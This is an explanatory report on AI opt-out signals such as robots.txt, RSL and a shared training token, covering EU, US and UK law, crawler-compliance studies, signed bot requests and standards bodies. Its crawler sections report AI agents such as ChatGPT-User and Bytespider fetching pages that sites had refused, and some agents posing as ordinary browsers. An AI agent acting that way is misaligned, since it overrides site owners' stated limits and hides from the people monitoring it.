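So far, industry bodies have published faster than the IETF, though CoMP's unfinished draft is a counterexample. RSL went from launch to version 1.0 in three months, and Cloudflare released pay-per-crawl and Content Signals within three months of each other. The IETF's working group has missed two deadlines for a vocabulary much smaller than RSL's.

RSL developed quickly partly because the companies most likely to object weren't involved. Version 1.0's editors came from the RSL Collective, publishers such as Condé Nast and Ziff Davis, and technology companies such as Automattic, Fastly and Yahoo. None came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so the editors could settle the definition of search quickly. The IETF group is slow largely because those companies and the publishers have to agree.

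The committee calls its document a "Recommendation" and an official industry standard, but the only approval came from the committee itself. It also says the document extends RFC 9309, which belongs to the IETF, but that claim has no effect on crawler operators that haven't chosen to support the License line.

RSL's backers waited another eleven months after version 1.0 for their first commercial licensee. The shared training token had not been through a formal standards process either, but companies expected to obey it had backed it from the start, though it does not require them to pay.

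## What the law makes of a machine-readable signal

A refusal in robots.txt or a price in an RSL file has legal effect only where a rule gives it one. In the European Union, that rule is Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive. The United States and the United Kingdom have no equivalent.

### The European mining exception

Mining needs an exception to copyright because a program cannot analyse the flood article without copying it. The directive defines mining broadly, as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information.

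Under Article 4(3), the exception does not apply if the rights holder has "expressly reserved" the use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for content that is publicly available online. If a newspaper reserves its rights in an unsuitable form, the reservation has no effect, so form alone can decide a case.

Recital 18 of the directive treats only machine-readable means as appropriate for reserving rights in online content, yet its examples include a website's terms and conditions, which are usually written in prose for human readers. Germany's version of the rule, section 44b of its Copyright Act, drops the directive's words "such as" and accepts only a machine-readable reservation for works online.

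The separate exception for research organisations, in Article 3, has no opt-out.

### Prose terms in the Hamburg courts

The German photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a nonprofit that compiles open datasets for AI training. The dataset at issue contains 5.85 billion image-text pairs, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026). While building it, LAION downloaded one of Kneschke's photographs from a stock agency's website and compared the picture with its description. According to Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, the agency's terms of service and the site's source code both contained a clause, in ordinary language, that prohibited "automated programs" from scraping or downloading. Kneschke argued that this clause was a valid reservation of rights.

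The Hamburg District Court dismissed the claim on 27 September 2024 under the scientific research exception. It did not have to rule on the clause, but it suggested that prose could count as machine-readable. It reasoned in part that the law should not let developers build ever better language models without expecting them to use such models to read a refusal. Most lawyers had taken the opposite view, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Kneschke vs. LAION*. A lawyer quoted by Law360 pointed out that the court's remark was not part of the judgment.

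On 10 December 2025 the Higher Regional Court also ruled for LAION, but it rejected the clause. It held that "machine-readable" is technology-neutral, and that a declaration qualifies if a machine can both perceive and interpret it (Freshfields' *AI training copyright part 2*). Prose could in principle pass that test, but the claimant has to prove that the reservation was machine-readable when the defendant made the copy (ECIJA's *Germany*, 2026). Kneschke had not shown that software could interpret such a clause in 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture.

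The wording was also a problem because the clause did not mention mining, so a program would have had to work out whether a ban on "automated programs" included it. The court said this "requires machine text comprehension". Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* takes this as evidence that opt-outs need a shared vocabulary as well as a readable format.

The test applies as of the date of copying, so a prose refusal on the newspaper's site might have been ineffective against a crawler in 2021 but effective against one today. Wolters Kluwer doubts that the court would reach the same conclusion on identical facts from 2025. Each lawsuit would need evidence about what software could do when the copying took place.

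Kneschke had not written the clause himself, but the court accepted that an agency's reservation can in principle benefit the photographer whose work it sells, according to Grünecker's *AI and Copyright*. If the freelancer sells the flood photograph through an agency, a valid reservation on the agency's site could therefore protect it. The newspaper's robots.txt is a weaker basis for protection, because the newspaper has permission only to print the picture.

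LAION won because the court found that both the general mining exception and the research exception covered what it did, and heise online's *AI Training* notes that a reservation has no effect on the research exception. Commercial developers cannot rely on LAION's status as a research body, so they have to respect valid reservations if they download the pictures themselves to train a model.

The judgment is less clear about AI training. Freshfields describes the court as assuming that the mining exception covers training in principle, but Technology's Legal Edge's *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (2025) reports that the court saw no need to decide whether the later training of generative models qualifies, because the case concerned the making of a dataset. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal in September 2026 (dpa-AFX's *Streit um KI-Datensatz* (2026)) and may settle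 some of this. Zeitgeistish gives the ruling date as 17 December.

### DPG Media and the opinion in Like Company

A year before the Hamburg appeal, a Dutch court took a strict view of how publishers must reserve their rights. The publisher DPG Media had sued Knowledge Exchange, whose news-aggregation service automatically reused publishers' RSS feeds. On 30 October 2024 the Amsterdam District Court treated Recital 18 as binding and required a machine-readable reservation for anything online, according to Mondaq's *AI and the redefinition of law in code*. The publishers had refused certain AI crawlers by name, and the court did not accept this as a reservation against the aggregator. On that approach, a newspaper that refuses only named crawlers in robots.txt may not have reserved its rights against any others.

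The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has not yet ruled on what counts as a valid reservation. Its first generative AI case comes from Hungary, where Like Company, which runs several web portals, sued Google over the Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered a non-binding opinion proposing a solution to the judges, who have only begun to deliberate.

Szpunar advised the judges not to answer the questions about training. There was no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and the company relied on a right that covers only the "online use" of press publications, which in his view does not include training. He still addressed the issue for completeness and concluded that the mining exception generally permits training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*,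 2026). He warns that some of his views on the hypothetical questions are provisional (Szpunar, *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, 2026).

His remarks on opt-outs matter more for publishers. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EuGH-Gutachten* that Szpunar named robots.txt as a common way to reserve rights and also mentioned Google-Extended. Google-Extended is a policy token, so the shared token against training would probably qualify by the same reasoning. Szpunar thought even a reservation in a site's terms of use could be enough if current crawlers reliably understand it, which is close to the Hamburg test. He called uniform standards ideal and said they were on their way.

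Chatbot answers raise a separate issue, because EU law gives press publishers their own right over online uses of their publications. Szpunar proposed that a chatbot which retrieves an article can infringe that right in either of two situations:

- The chatbot reached the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall.
- The answer reuses the article's form of expression so recognisably that readers no longer need the original.

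Anyone is still free to repeat facts. The example Like Company gave, a Gemini summary of an article about a singer who wanted to bring dolphins to Lake Balaton, does not appear to meet the test. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that the summary included the dimensions of a pool the article never mentioned.

The opinion favours Google on training, but it rejects Google's argument that publishers implicitly license chatbots to reuse articles they leave open to everyone. So a newspaper that publishes no signal permits mining, but in Szpunar's view it does not consent to Gemini reusing its articles in answers. Refusing grounding in robots.txt might still have little effect, because Szpunar's first situation concerns "effective" technical measures, and a crawler can ignore a line of text.

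### The AI Act and the Code of Practice

Under copyright law, a newspaper has to find out that a company copied its article and then sue. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, adds a duty that a regulator can enforce. Article 53(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, they must "identify and comply with" reservations of rights made under Article 4(3) of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, "including through state-of-the-art technologies".

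The Commission can fine a provider that fails to meet this duty, and Wolters Kluwer says the model could also be withdrawn from the European market. The Act's preamble extends the duty to providers that sell models in the EU but train them elsewhere. Lawyers disagree about how far a preamble can extend European copyright rules beyond Europe.

Article 53 does not name a format, but a voluntary Code of Practice does. Independent experts delivered the Code to the Commission in July 2025. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. Measure 1.3 of the Code's copyright chapter commits signatories to use crawlers that "read and follow" robots.txt as specified in the IETF's RFC 9309. Signatories must also comply with other protocols that meet certain conditions, which the Disruptive Competition Project (Project DISCO) summarises.

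| Protocol | What has to happen before signatories must follow it |
|---|---|
| robots.txt | Nothing further |
| One adopted by an international or European standardisation organisation | Adoption by that organisation |
| Any other | It must be state of the art, technically implementable, widely adopted and "generally agreed" in inclusive talks at EU level |

A protocol backed by a recognised standards body can therefore come within the Code without the general agreement that other protocols need. TDMRep is a community group report without that backing, so it needs general agreement.

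It is less clear whether the signatories' commitment covers the shared training token. Kelley wrote the token in ordinary robots.txt syntax, which suggests that signatories already have to follow it. But the token is about the use of content for training, not just instructions to crawlers, which are what the commitment concerns. A signatory that had not announced support could therefore argue that the commitment does not cover the token until the IETF adopts it.

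The Code leaves rights holders free to reserve their rights in any appropriate manner. If the newspaper uses a valid method that the Code does not cover, it can still sue a signatory that ignores the reservation.

### The Commission's unfinished list

The Commission consulted the public over the winter of 2025–26 to identify protocols in the last category. It started from a 2025 EU Intellectual Property Office study of the technical measures rights holders were already using, and asked how feasible and widely adopted each one was, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. It also invited respondents to workshops where rights holders, AI companies and others would try to agree on a list. The Commission would publish the agreed list and review it at least every two years.

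*AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?*, by the picture agency association CEPIC, counts seven protocols under evaluation. Project DISCO reports that TDMRep and the CAWG protocol, which adds rights reservations to signed Content Credentials, received particular attention. IPTC responded both as the maker of another mechanism, the Data Mining field for photographs, and as a participant in the work on TDMRep, C2PA and the IETF's drafts.

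The consultation and the first workshop, in June 2026, produced strong disagreement. Project DISCO argued that the Commission is not a standards body, may only facilitate discussion, and should rely on organisations such as the IETF instead of choosing formats itself. It also complained, partly on its own behalf, that the Commission had excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, leaving AI developers underrepresented. Rights holders have reason to resist its proposal, since it would mean waiting for an IETF group that has already missed two deadlines.

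The Commission postponed the second workshop and apparently still had no list in the autumn. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), a submission of 19 October to a separate Commission consultation on copyright, listed "No agreed standard" as one of the main problems with opt-outs. Creative Commons proposed that the EU develop a standard together with a registry of reservations.

Some legislators want to go beyond opt-outs. In March the European Parliament voted to urge new rules protecting creative works from AI training, according to Euronews' *EU Parliament votes for ‘permanent’ fix for AI copyright* (2026). Such rules could make any list obsolete.

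### Fair use and the lawn sign in the United States

American law has no general mining exception and no procedure for reserving rights against one. Whether a company may train on the flood article without permission depends on fair use. Courts decide that case by case, weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. None of the four depends on whether the owner objected in advance.

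Courts have reached different results on fair use. In February 2025 a federal judge rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used Thomson Reuters' legal material to build a research tool. In June, two judges in California ruled on training in favour of Anthropic and Meta, which authors had sued. The judge in the Anthropic case found training on books highly transformative but did not excuse the company's library of pirated copies. The judge in the Meta case said the plaintiffs had presented too little evidence of market harm, and that AI companies could lose many other training cases.

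Both California judges declined to count lost fees for training itself as market harm, so a published price, such as one in an RSL licence, may not help a publisher prove market harm from a lost sale.

Publishers have also tried to enforce robots.txt through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET and PCMag, made this argument against OpenAI. MLex's *In loss for web publishers, US judge deems robots.txt weak* reports that a New York federal judge found the company's robots.txt files insufficient and compared them to a lawn sign. RFC 9309, the robots.txt standard, likewise states that its rules are not a form of access authorization. A login wall or a server that requires a valid token would be a stronger basis for such a claim.

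American courts have differed on whether a missing signal implies permission to copy. In *Field v. Google* (2006), an author knew that a "noarchive" tag would keep Google from showing stored copies of his pages but did not use it. A Nevada federal court held that he had implicitly licensed the copies. In 2013, a New York court refused to infer a licence for Meltwater, a news-monitoring company, from the absence of robots.txt restrictions on sites that carried Associated Press stories. An American publisher therefore has some reason to post a refusal even if no one has to obey it, because it makes consent harder to infer.

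### Britain's order to Google

The UK's copyright exception for text and data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies the flood article in Britain to train a commercial model needs a licence whether or not the newspaper has published a signal.

| Place | Commercial training when the newspaper has no signal | When the newspaper has refused in a valid form |
|---|---|---|
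| European Union | Generally lawful under the mining exception, if access was lawful | The company needs a licence |
| United States | Depends on fair use | Still depends on fair use |
| United Kingdom | The company needs a licence for copying done there | The same |

Copyright does not solve the newspaper's problem with search, because a publisher that wants readers from Google has little power to set terms. The UK has approached this through competition law. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) gave Google "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator impose rules of conduct on a dominant company. In January 2026 the CMA proposed that publishers should be able to keep their content out of AI features such as AI Overviews without leaving search, and later that year it required controls over AI search.

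Google's Search Console opt-out for AI Overviews and AI Mode avoids the disputes over form that occupied the Hamburg courts. Google designed the setting, so it cannot plausibly say that its systems failed to understand the owner's refusal. But the setting applies only to Google, and only someone with control of the newspaper's Search Console account can use it, so the freelancer cannot withdraw the photograph that way.

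The European Commission has also sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether Google's AI search opt-out is adequate, with replies due on 28 August 2026, according to Stanciuc (2026, *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*).

### What a standard adds in court

If the newspaper sues an AI company in Germany for training on the flood article, the Hamburg approach requires it to show that software could perceive and interpret its reservation on the day the company copied the article. For a prose clause, the newspaper would need expert evidence about the crawlers and language models of the time, but if it had used a published standard that crawlers already read, it could point to the specification and its date. With a standard vocabulary, the court would also not have to decide whether a phrase like "automated programs" includes mining.

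The newspaper would still have to prove what its signal was when the crawler visited. It would need a dated copy of its robots.txt file, because the file on its server today doesn't show what a crawler found two years ago.

AI companies would gain certainty as well. A company that reads the agreed format can show that it looked for reservations. If the test is instead what machines can understand, the company has to guess how many pages of terms a court would expect its software to read. This may be why both sides call for a standard. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that the European opt-out can work only with clear criteria for a valid reservation, which in practice means standardised, machine-readable ones.

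A standard gives rights holders certainty about how to state their terms, but no new rights. In the EU, the newspaper can already reserve its articles against commercial mining without a standard. Even with one, the law would not let it refuse a university's scientific mining or stop a chatbot from repeating the facts of the flood.

A publisher that relies on a standard can also reserve less than the law allows. Article 4(3) lets the newspaper withhold its articles from all mining outside scientific research, while the shared token covers only training generative models. If the newspaper replaced a general TDMRep reservation with the token, a company could argue that it was free to mine the articles for anything else, such as training a classifier to sort news stories for advertisers.

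## Whether crawlers and agents read and obey the signals

A crawler can fail to honour a refusal in robots.txt either by never requesting the file or by requesting it and fetching the refused pages anyway. Studies since 2024 have looked for both failures, and the results depend heavily on the kind of program. Training and search crawlers from large companies have mostly obeyed the file, but user-triggered agents often have not. Several companies now say in their documentation that the rules may not apply to such agents.

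### Crawlers on test sites

The most direct test is to publish a site that refuses every AI crawler and see which ones fetch its pages. From September 2024 to March 2025, the researchers who surveyed artists about robots.txt logged every request to two websites they had set up. One site's robots.txt refused all crawlers with an asterisk, and the other's refused AI crawlers by name.

Nine AI crawlers visited the researchers' two small sites. Seven obeyed robots.txt, including OpenAI's GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, Anthropic's ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's CCBot. ByteDance's Bytespider requested robots.txt and then fetched pages the file disallowed. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without requesting the file, although nobody had asked it to visit. Two sites are a small sample, and a crawler might behave differently on a busy newspaper's site. But the researchers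 knew exactly what rules each crawler faced, which is hard to establish on other people's sites.

In November 2024 the researchers also asked AI assistants to open the pages. ChatGPT's and Meta's own assistants requested robots.txt and did not open the pages. The researchers then tested 23 assistants run by other companies and available through ChatGPT's app store. Twenty never requested robots.txt, and only one read and obeyed it.

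By autumn 2026 ChatGPT-User no longer requested robots.txt. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) tested the search services that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google offer to developers, as well as ten consumer apps, between 15 September and 10 November. They asked each service about pages on two websites of their own. A tag in each page's address let them match requests in the server logs to the service they had asked, whatever name the agent gave.

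| Company | Name the agent gave | Requests per question (median) | Did it request robots.txt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | 1 | No |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | 1 | Yes, within the hour before 99.9% of page requests |
| xAI | That of an ordinary browser | 6 | None that the researchers could attribute to it |

Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI's and xAI's agents did not read robots.txt, and concluded that the two companies do not honour it. But the test could not show whether any agent, including Claude-User, obeys a refusal, because both websites allowed every crawler everywhere.

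An agent could also follow rules that another of the company's crawlers had collected. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025) describes a test in which OAI-SearchBot requested robots.txt several times when nobody was asking ChatGPT about the site. This is an unlikely explanation for ChatGPT-User's behavior, though, because OpenAI no longer promises in its documentation that the agent will follow robots.txt.

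None of the agents followed the Retry-After header, another standard signal, which an overloaded server sends to request a delay before the next attempt. When a server refused access to a page or could not find it, OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents stopped after one request, while xAI's sent 4 to 14.

### TollBit's figures and the 15%

TollBit sells publishers tools to monitor AI bots and charge them for access, and its reports draw on traffic to its customers' sites. It counts any request for a disallowed address as a bypass, regardless of the operator's documentation. Its figures since 2024 don't all measure the same thing, so they aren't a consistent series. The late-2025 figures come from Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*.

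| Period | Bypassed robots.txt | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2024 | 3.3% | Requests from all AI bots |
| April–June 2025 | 13.26% | Requests from all AI bots |
| October–December 2025 | 30% | All AI scrapes |
| October–December 2025 | 42% | Scrapes by ChatGPT-User |
| January–June 2026 | About 15% | Identified page-fetching agents on European sites |

The rise from 3.3% to 30% does not necessarily mean that individual bots became less obedient, because publishers were adding Disallow lines throughout the period. If ChatGPT-User fetched 100 pages a day from the newspaper, and the newspaper then added a Disallow line for it, TollBit would count no bypasses before the change and 100 a day afterwards, even though the agent behaved the same way.

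TollBit also saw the mix of bots change between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, with training crawls falling by around 15% and fetches for user questions rising by around 33%. This shift would raise the average bypass rate if user-triggered agents bypass refusals more often than training crawlers do. It may be limited to TollBit's customers, since Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on* (2026) reports that training grew from 22% of crawler requests in spring 2025 to 52% in June 2026.

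The 15% figure comes from TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026), subtitled "The Bad Bots", which covers the first half of 2026. On 14 August, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT’s Fetch Bot* described it as the share of identified AI page-fetchers that reached addresses European sites had disallowed. By 27 September, a picture caption in Rijo's *Explaining robots.txt* (2026) had shortened this to the claim that 15% of AI fetchers in Europe "ignored robots.txt".

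The shorter version claims more than TollBit measured. A program can read a refusal and go ahead because its operator thinks the rule does not apply, or it can be using a copy of the file that is a few hours old. Search Engine Journal also describes the figure as a share of agents, not of requests, so it doesn't measure how many refused pages they fetched.

The figure may also understate how often a refusal fails. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each fetched disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had named them. Many other agents seldom faced a refusal. Only 9% of European sites disallowed Claude-User, for example, and PPC Land (2026) points out that an agent cannot break a rule if no site has named it. The count also leaves out agents that disguise themselves.

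TollBit's sample also does not represent Europe as a whole. Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds* puts the sample at 3,906 publishers, 456 of them European. TollBit found that AI bots ignored the median European site's refusals nearly three times as often as the median North American site's. It also found far more scraping in Europe, but Cloudflare and the bot-blocking company DataDome did not see the same regional gap in their own traffic, and neither gave a figure for compliance.

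### A billion requests in November

When Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI backed the shared training token, another statistic seemed to show that their crawlers rarely checked robots.txt. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*, reported on 10 November that the crawlers had made roughly 1 billion requests in 30 days, of which 0.15% were for robots.txt. The count comes from ScalePost, which measures visibility in AI products and tracked more than 50 publisher properties. Abu-Fadel apparently took it from a Digiday explainer about the token.

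The percentage is small because one copy of robots.txt covers many pages. If ScalePost tracked 50 properties, the numbers work out as follows:

- 0.15% of 1 billion is 1.5 million requests for robots.txt.
- Over 50 properties and 30 days, that is 1,000 requests per property per day.
- The crawlers' other requests came to about 666,000 per property per day.

The standard normally lets a crawler keep robots.txt for 24 hours, so a crawler that does this needs to request the file about once a day from each host. Even if every property had several hosts and every company several crawlers, 1,000 requests a day would be more than enough.

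ScalePost's count is weak evidence either way. An agent that never requests the file could still go unnoticed in the total, because other crawlers' requests would make up for it. The total also does not show whether any crawler went on to fetch a refused page.

### Is a user-triggered agent a browser?

The companies that run user-triggered agents disagree about whether robots.txt applies to them. By autumn 2026 their positions were:

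| Company | Agent | Position on robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT-User | The rules "may not apply", because a person starts the visit |
| Perplexity | Perplexity-User | The agent generally ignores the file, for the same reason |
| Google | Google-Agent | Fetchers of this type generally ignore the file |
| Anthropic | Claude-User | The agent respects the file |
| xAI | No distinct name | The documentation takes no position |

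According to PPC Land, OpenAI removed its wording about compliance for ChatGPT-User on 9 December 2025, and Google added Google-Agent to its list on 20 March 2026. OpenAI's behaviour apparently changed before its documentation did, since TollBit's 42% covers the fourth quarter of 2025, which had only about three weeks left on 9 December.

The companies argue that robots.txt has never applied to a person using a browser, so a reader who can open the flood article in Chrome should also be able to ask an assistant to open it. They say applying the file to assistants would let the newspaper decide what software its readers use. Their argument is strongest when the reader has named the page, and when the agent works inside the reader's own browser, as Perplexity's Comet does.

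Publishers reply that a program makes the request and often also chooses the page. The reader gets an answer written by a model and may never see the publisher's advertisements or subscription offer. Cloudflare has adopted this reasoning. Since 15 September 2026, for domains that join its network, it has blocked agents and training crawlers by default on pages with advertisements. It argues that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page.

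Chen and colleagues found that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI answered one person's question from a page they had fetched for somebody else. This weakens the comparison with a browser, which keeps copies for its own user. A service that keeps copies for everyone is closer to a search engine's store of pages, which crawlers fill and robots.txt governs. The three companies also largely ignored Cache-Control, the header with which a site limits how long others may reuse a copy, so answers could reflect an old version of a page for 30 minutes to more than a day.

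This objection applies more to some companies than to others. In TollBit's 2025 test, Gemini reused a page for about 15 minutes and only for the same account, which is much closer to what a browser does. The objection would no longer apply to a company that stopped sharing copies, and only the dispute about who reads the page would remain.

Until the companies agree, a publisher can rely more on refusing OAI-SearchBot than on refusing ChatGPT-User. OpenAI documents that it honours a refusal of OAI-SearchBot, which removes a site from ChatGPT's search answers except as a plain link. Search Engine Journal warns that a site that refuses both gives up visibility for a control that may not work.

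### Why breaches of use preferences are harder to see

A crawler that breaks a fetching rule does so on the publisher's own server, so the publisher can look for breaches in its logs. If GPTBot requests /news/flood, the newspaper's log will contain the time, the address requested, the name the crawler gave and the network address it came from. The newspaper can check that entry against its robots.txt file from the same day to see whether the page was disallowed, though it may still have to prove that the visitor really was GPTBot.

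Training happens on the company's machines weeks or months after a crawler collects an article, and the log entry looks the same whether the article was collected for search or for training. Separate crawler names help only if the company keeps the purposes separate afterwards. PPC Land reports that, according to OpenAI's documentation, the company may use a single crawl for both purposes if a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot. Cloudflare classes more than 36% of crawler requests as coming from mixed-use crawlers, which combine purposes such as search and training.

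The company may have obtained the flood article without visiting the newspaper's site. Paul Bannister of Raptive, which represents publishers, told Digiday that the four backers of the training token had not promised to avoid material from third-party scrapers or Common Crawl. An AI company could therefore obey the token on every page its own crawlers fetch and still train on the article.

Grounding leaves more evidence than training, because an answer often repeats details of the page. Chen and colleagues put unguessable codes in their test pages and asked each service to quote them. A correct code showed that the service had read the page. If the log showed no new request, the service was using a stored copy. A newspaper that has refused AI use could plant a code in an article and ask chatbots about it. It would have to allow for a delay, since a service might still hold a copy from before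 the refusal.

### Audits, summaries and memorised text

The code test works poorly for training because a model is unlikely to reproduce a string that appeared on one page. Outsiders can instead turn off web search, give a model the opening of an article, and see whether it continues word for word. If it reproduces several paragraphs of the flood article, it almost certainly trained on a copy. But the copy could have come from a partner site, or date from before the newspaper refused training. If a model recites a 2024 article in 2027, for example, its copy may have been collected before the token was first proposed in October 2026, in which case collecting it did not breach the token. A model that fails the test may still have trained on the article, since models mostly memorise passages that recur often in their data.

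Training-data summaries could show which sites a company collected from, but not which individual works it took. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained on, and the Commission's template asks large providers to list the top 10% of the domains they scraped, by amount of content. A newspaper that finds its domain on the list knows that the company collected material there, but not whether that included the flood article or whether the company collected it before the refusal. A small site would probably not appear on the list even if the company had scraped all of its content.

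When a developer publishes its dataset, outsiders can check each item. *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025) compared an open set of images and captions with the robots.txt files of the sites they came from. The top 50 domains supplied 11.6 million items. For half of those items, the site's file named GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, and 93% of that half came from sites that refused it completely. These figures show that many rights holders would object to what is in the set, which they could not have discovered if the set were private. The figures do not measure breaches, because GPTBot may not have collected any of the images and the sites may have added the refusals later.

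For private datasets, only an auditor with access to the company's records could do better. The auditor would need each page's address, the date the crawler fetched it, and the preference in force at the time. A company that discards the header and the robots.txt file after crawling could not produce that preference, even if it had obeyed every one. Audits would therefore be much easier if companies stored each signal with its page, which they also need to do to honour it months later.

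### Signed requests

All the traffic studies depend on knowing which program made a request, but a program can send a false name. Servers have mostly checked names against network addresses. OpenAI publishes the address ranges its crawlers use, but Anthropic published none when TollBit tested Claude in 2025. Claude's requests came from Google Cloud addresses, and anyone can rent a machine there.

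Web Bot Auth replaces this check with a digital signature. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, an IETF standard for signing parts of a web request, and Known Agents' *2025 Year In Review*, from a company that tracks bots, lists it among the methods that emerged that year. It works like this:

1. The crawler's operator creates two linked keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website.
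2. For each request, the crawler uses the private key to sign a few details, including the host it is contacting and the time at which the signature expires. It adds the signature to the request's headers.
3. The newspaper's server, or the CDN in front of it, obtains the public key and checks the signature.
4. If the check succeeds, the request came from someone who holds the operator's private key. Anyone who copies the signature cannot use it on a different host or after it expires.

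Signed requests make it safer for a publisher to rely on the name a crawler gives. The publisher can admit a company that has paid for access without admitting impostors that use its crawler's name. If a crawler sends a signed request for a page it was told not to fetch, its operator will find it hard to deny responsibility. An operator whose crawler is impersonated can point to the missing signature.

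A signature does not show what the operator will do with the page. A company that signs its requests can still train on articles whose owners have refused. The signer may also be a different company from the one that wants the page, because many agents run on rented tools. Cloudflare has proposed that such tools pass on the name of the company they work for and a declared use, for example `Forwarded: for="openai";use="reference"`. The declared use would be a promise, like any other preference. Cloudflare would withdraw trusted status from bots that abuse the signals, which it considers "a deterrent with teeth" because its network covers more than 20% of web domains.

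Operators also need a reason to sign. In the October 2026 test of popular domains, servers refused declared AI agents far more often than an unknown research bot, so an agent that identifies itself can lose access. Signing helps only where a site or CDN turns away unsigned programs, which requires it to recognise them as programs. TollBit describes agents that run in ordinary browsers and look like human visitors in a site's logs, and Chen and colleagues found that most of xAI's requests did not come from data centres. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), a benchmark of how online shops treat shopping agents, cites studies that found such agents can be distinguished from people by their behaviour, but that tests such as CAPTCHAs do not reliably stop them. TollBit wants the law to require every automated visitor to identify itself.

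## IETF, W3C or ISO: which body should host the standard

The choice of host affects who writes the definitions, how long they take and which laws can cite the result, though no standards body can make a crawler obey a signal. The work is currently split among the three bodies. An IETF group is writing a vocabulary, W3C hosts the community group behind TDMRep, and ISO has published ISO 24138, whose codes identify copies of a work but carry no terms. The main argument for official approval from ISO or W3C is legal, but how useful that approval would be depends partly on how each body works.

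### Who takes part and who decides

A freelance photographer who wants to change the draft definition of AI use can join the IETF working group's mailing list and propose new wording the same day, because the IETF has no membership and people take part as individuals. At W3C, anyone can join a community group, but the working groups that write its standards consist of people from fee-paying member organisations and a few invited experts. At ISO, national standards bodies appoint the experts, so the photographer would first have to persuade one, such as DIN in Germany, to appoint them.

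The IETF decides by rough consensus, not by vote. Rough consensus means that the group has considered and answered every serious objection, even if some people still disagree. Polls like the one in Toronto on the word "verbatim" only help a group's chairs judge whether it has been reached. One person with a sound objection can hold up a draft, and a company gains little by sending 20 employees to support the same position. The method works badly when the parties want opposite things, as many publishers and AI companies do over grounding.

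W3C also seeks consensus but adds a review by its whole membership, according to *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (W3C, 2023). Since 18 August 2025, that review has taken place at the Candidate Recommendation stage, because W3C removed a later stage to reduce paperwork (W3C, 2025).

ISO counts votes by country. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If 30 participating countries vote, 21 for and 9 against, the draft meets the two-thirds requirement but fails because 30% of the votes are against it.

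None of these arrangements represents publishers, readers and AI companies evenly. The Internet Architecture Board, an IETF committee unrelated to the advertising industry's IAB Tech Lab, told the European Commission that influence at the IETF depends on competence (IAB, 2025). People usually gain that competence through research or by building or running products based on the specifications, which favours companies with many engineers over photographers.

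Formal bodies draw similar complaints. On 3 December 2026, three small-business groups asked for stronger representation in European standard-setting, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026). A week earlier, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in the drafting of the EU's AI standards, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

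### Patents, price, testing and upkeep

| | IETF | W3C | ISO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | Participants must disclose relevant patents they know of, but may charge for them | Working group participants promise free licences, with a chance to exclude named patents | Owners declare whether they will license free or on reasonable terms |
| Price of the text | Free | Free | Usually sold |
| Proof that it works | Not required for a first standard | Required before final approval | Not generally required |
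| Changes | A new document replaces the old one | W3C can revise the published text | Review at least every five years |

Patents matter little for a line such as "train-ai=n", though they could matter for software that recognises copies of a photograph. At W3C, participants can first exclude patents when a working group publishes its first public draft, according to a W3C (2025) talk on its process. TDMRep has not been through that step.

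Charging for a standard is a bigger obstacle when millions of small sites might use the signal it defines. A shop owner or a judge who wants to know whether "AI training" covers training a spam filter should not have to buy the definition. ISO can waive its charge, and has done so for some standards.

W3C's practice of writing shared tests would help with errors that go unreported under the IETF draft. A test could give every crawler's parser the line "Train-AI=n, search=y", which is invalid because of its capital letters, and check that they all discard it. Such tests cannot show whether a company keeps a publisher's article out of a training run.

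### How long real standards took

The ISO dates below come from the catalogue entries for the WCAG accessibility guidelines. ISO/IEC (2024) gives the date the draft was registered, and ISO/IEC (2025) the date the standard was published.

| Standard | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt (IETF) | First draft, July 2019 | September 2022 | 3 years 2 months |
| AI vocabulary (IETF) | Charter, 7 January 2025 | Unfinished in early December 2026 | 23 months so far |
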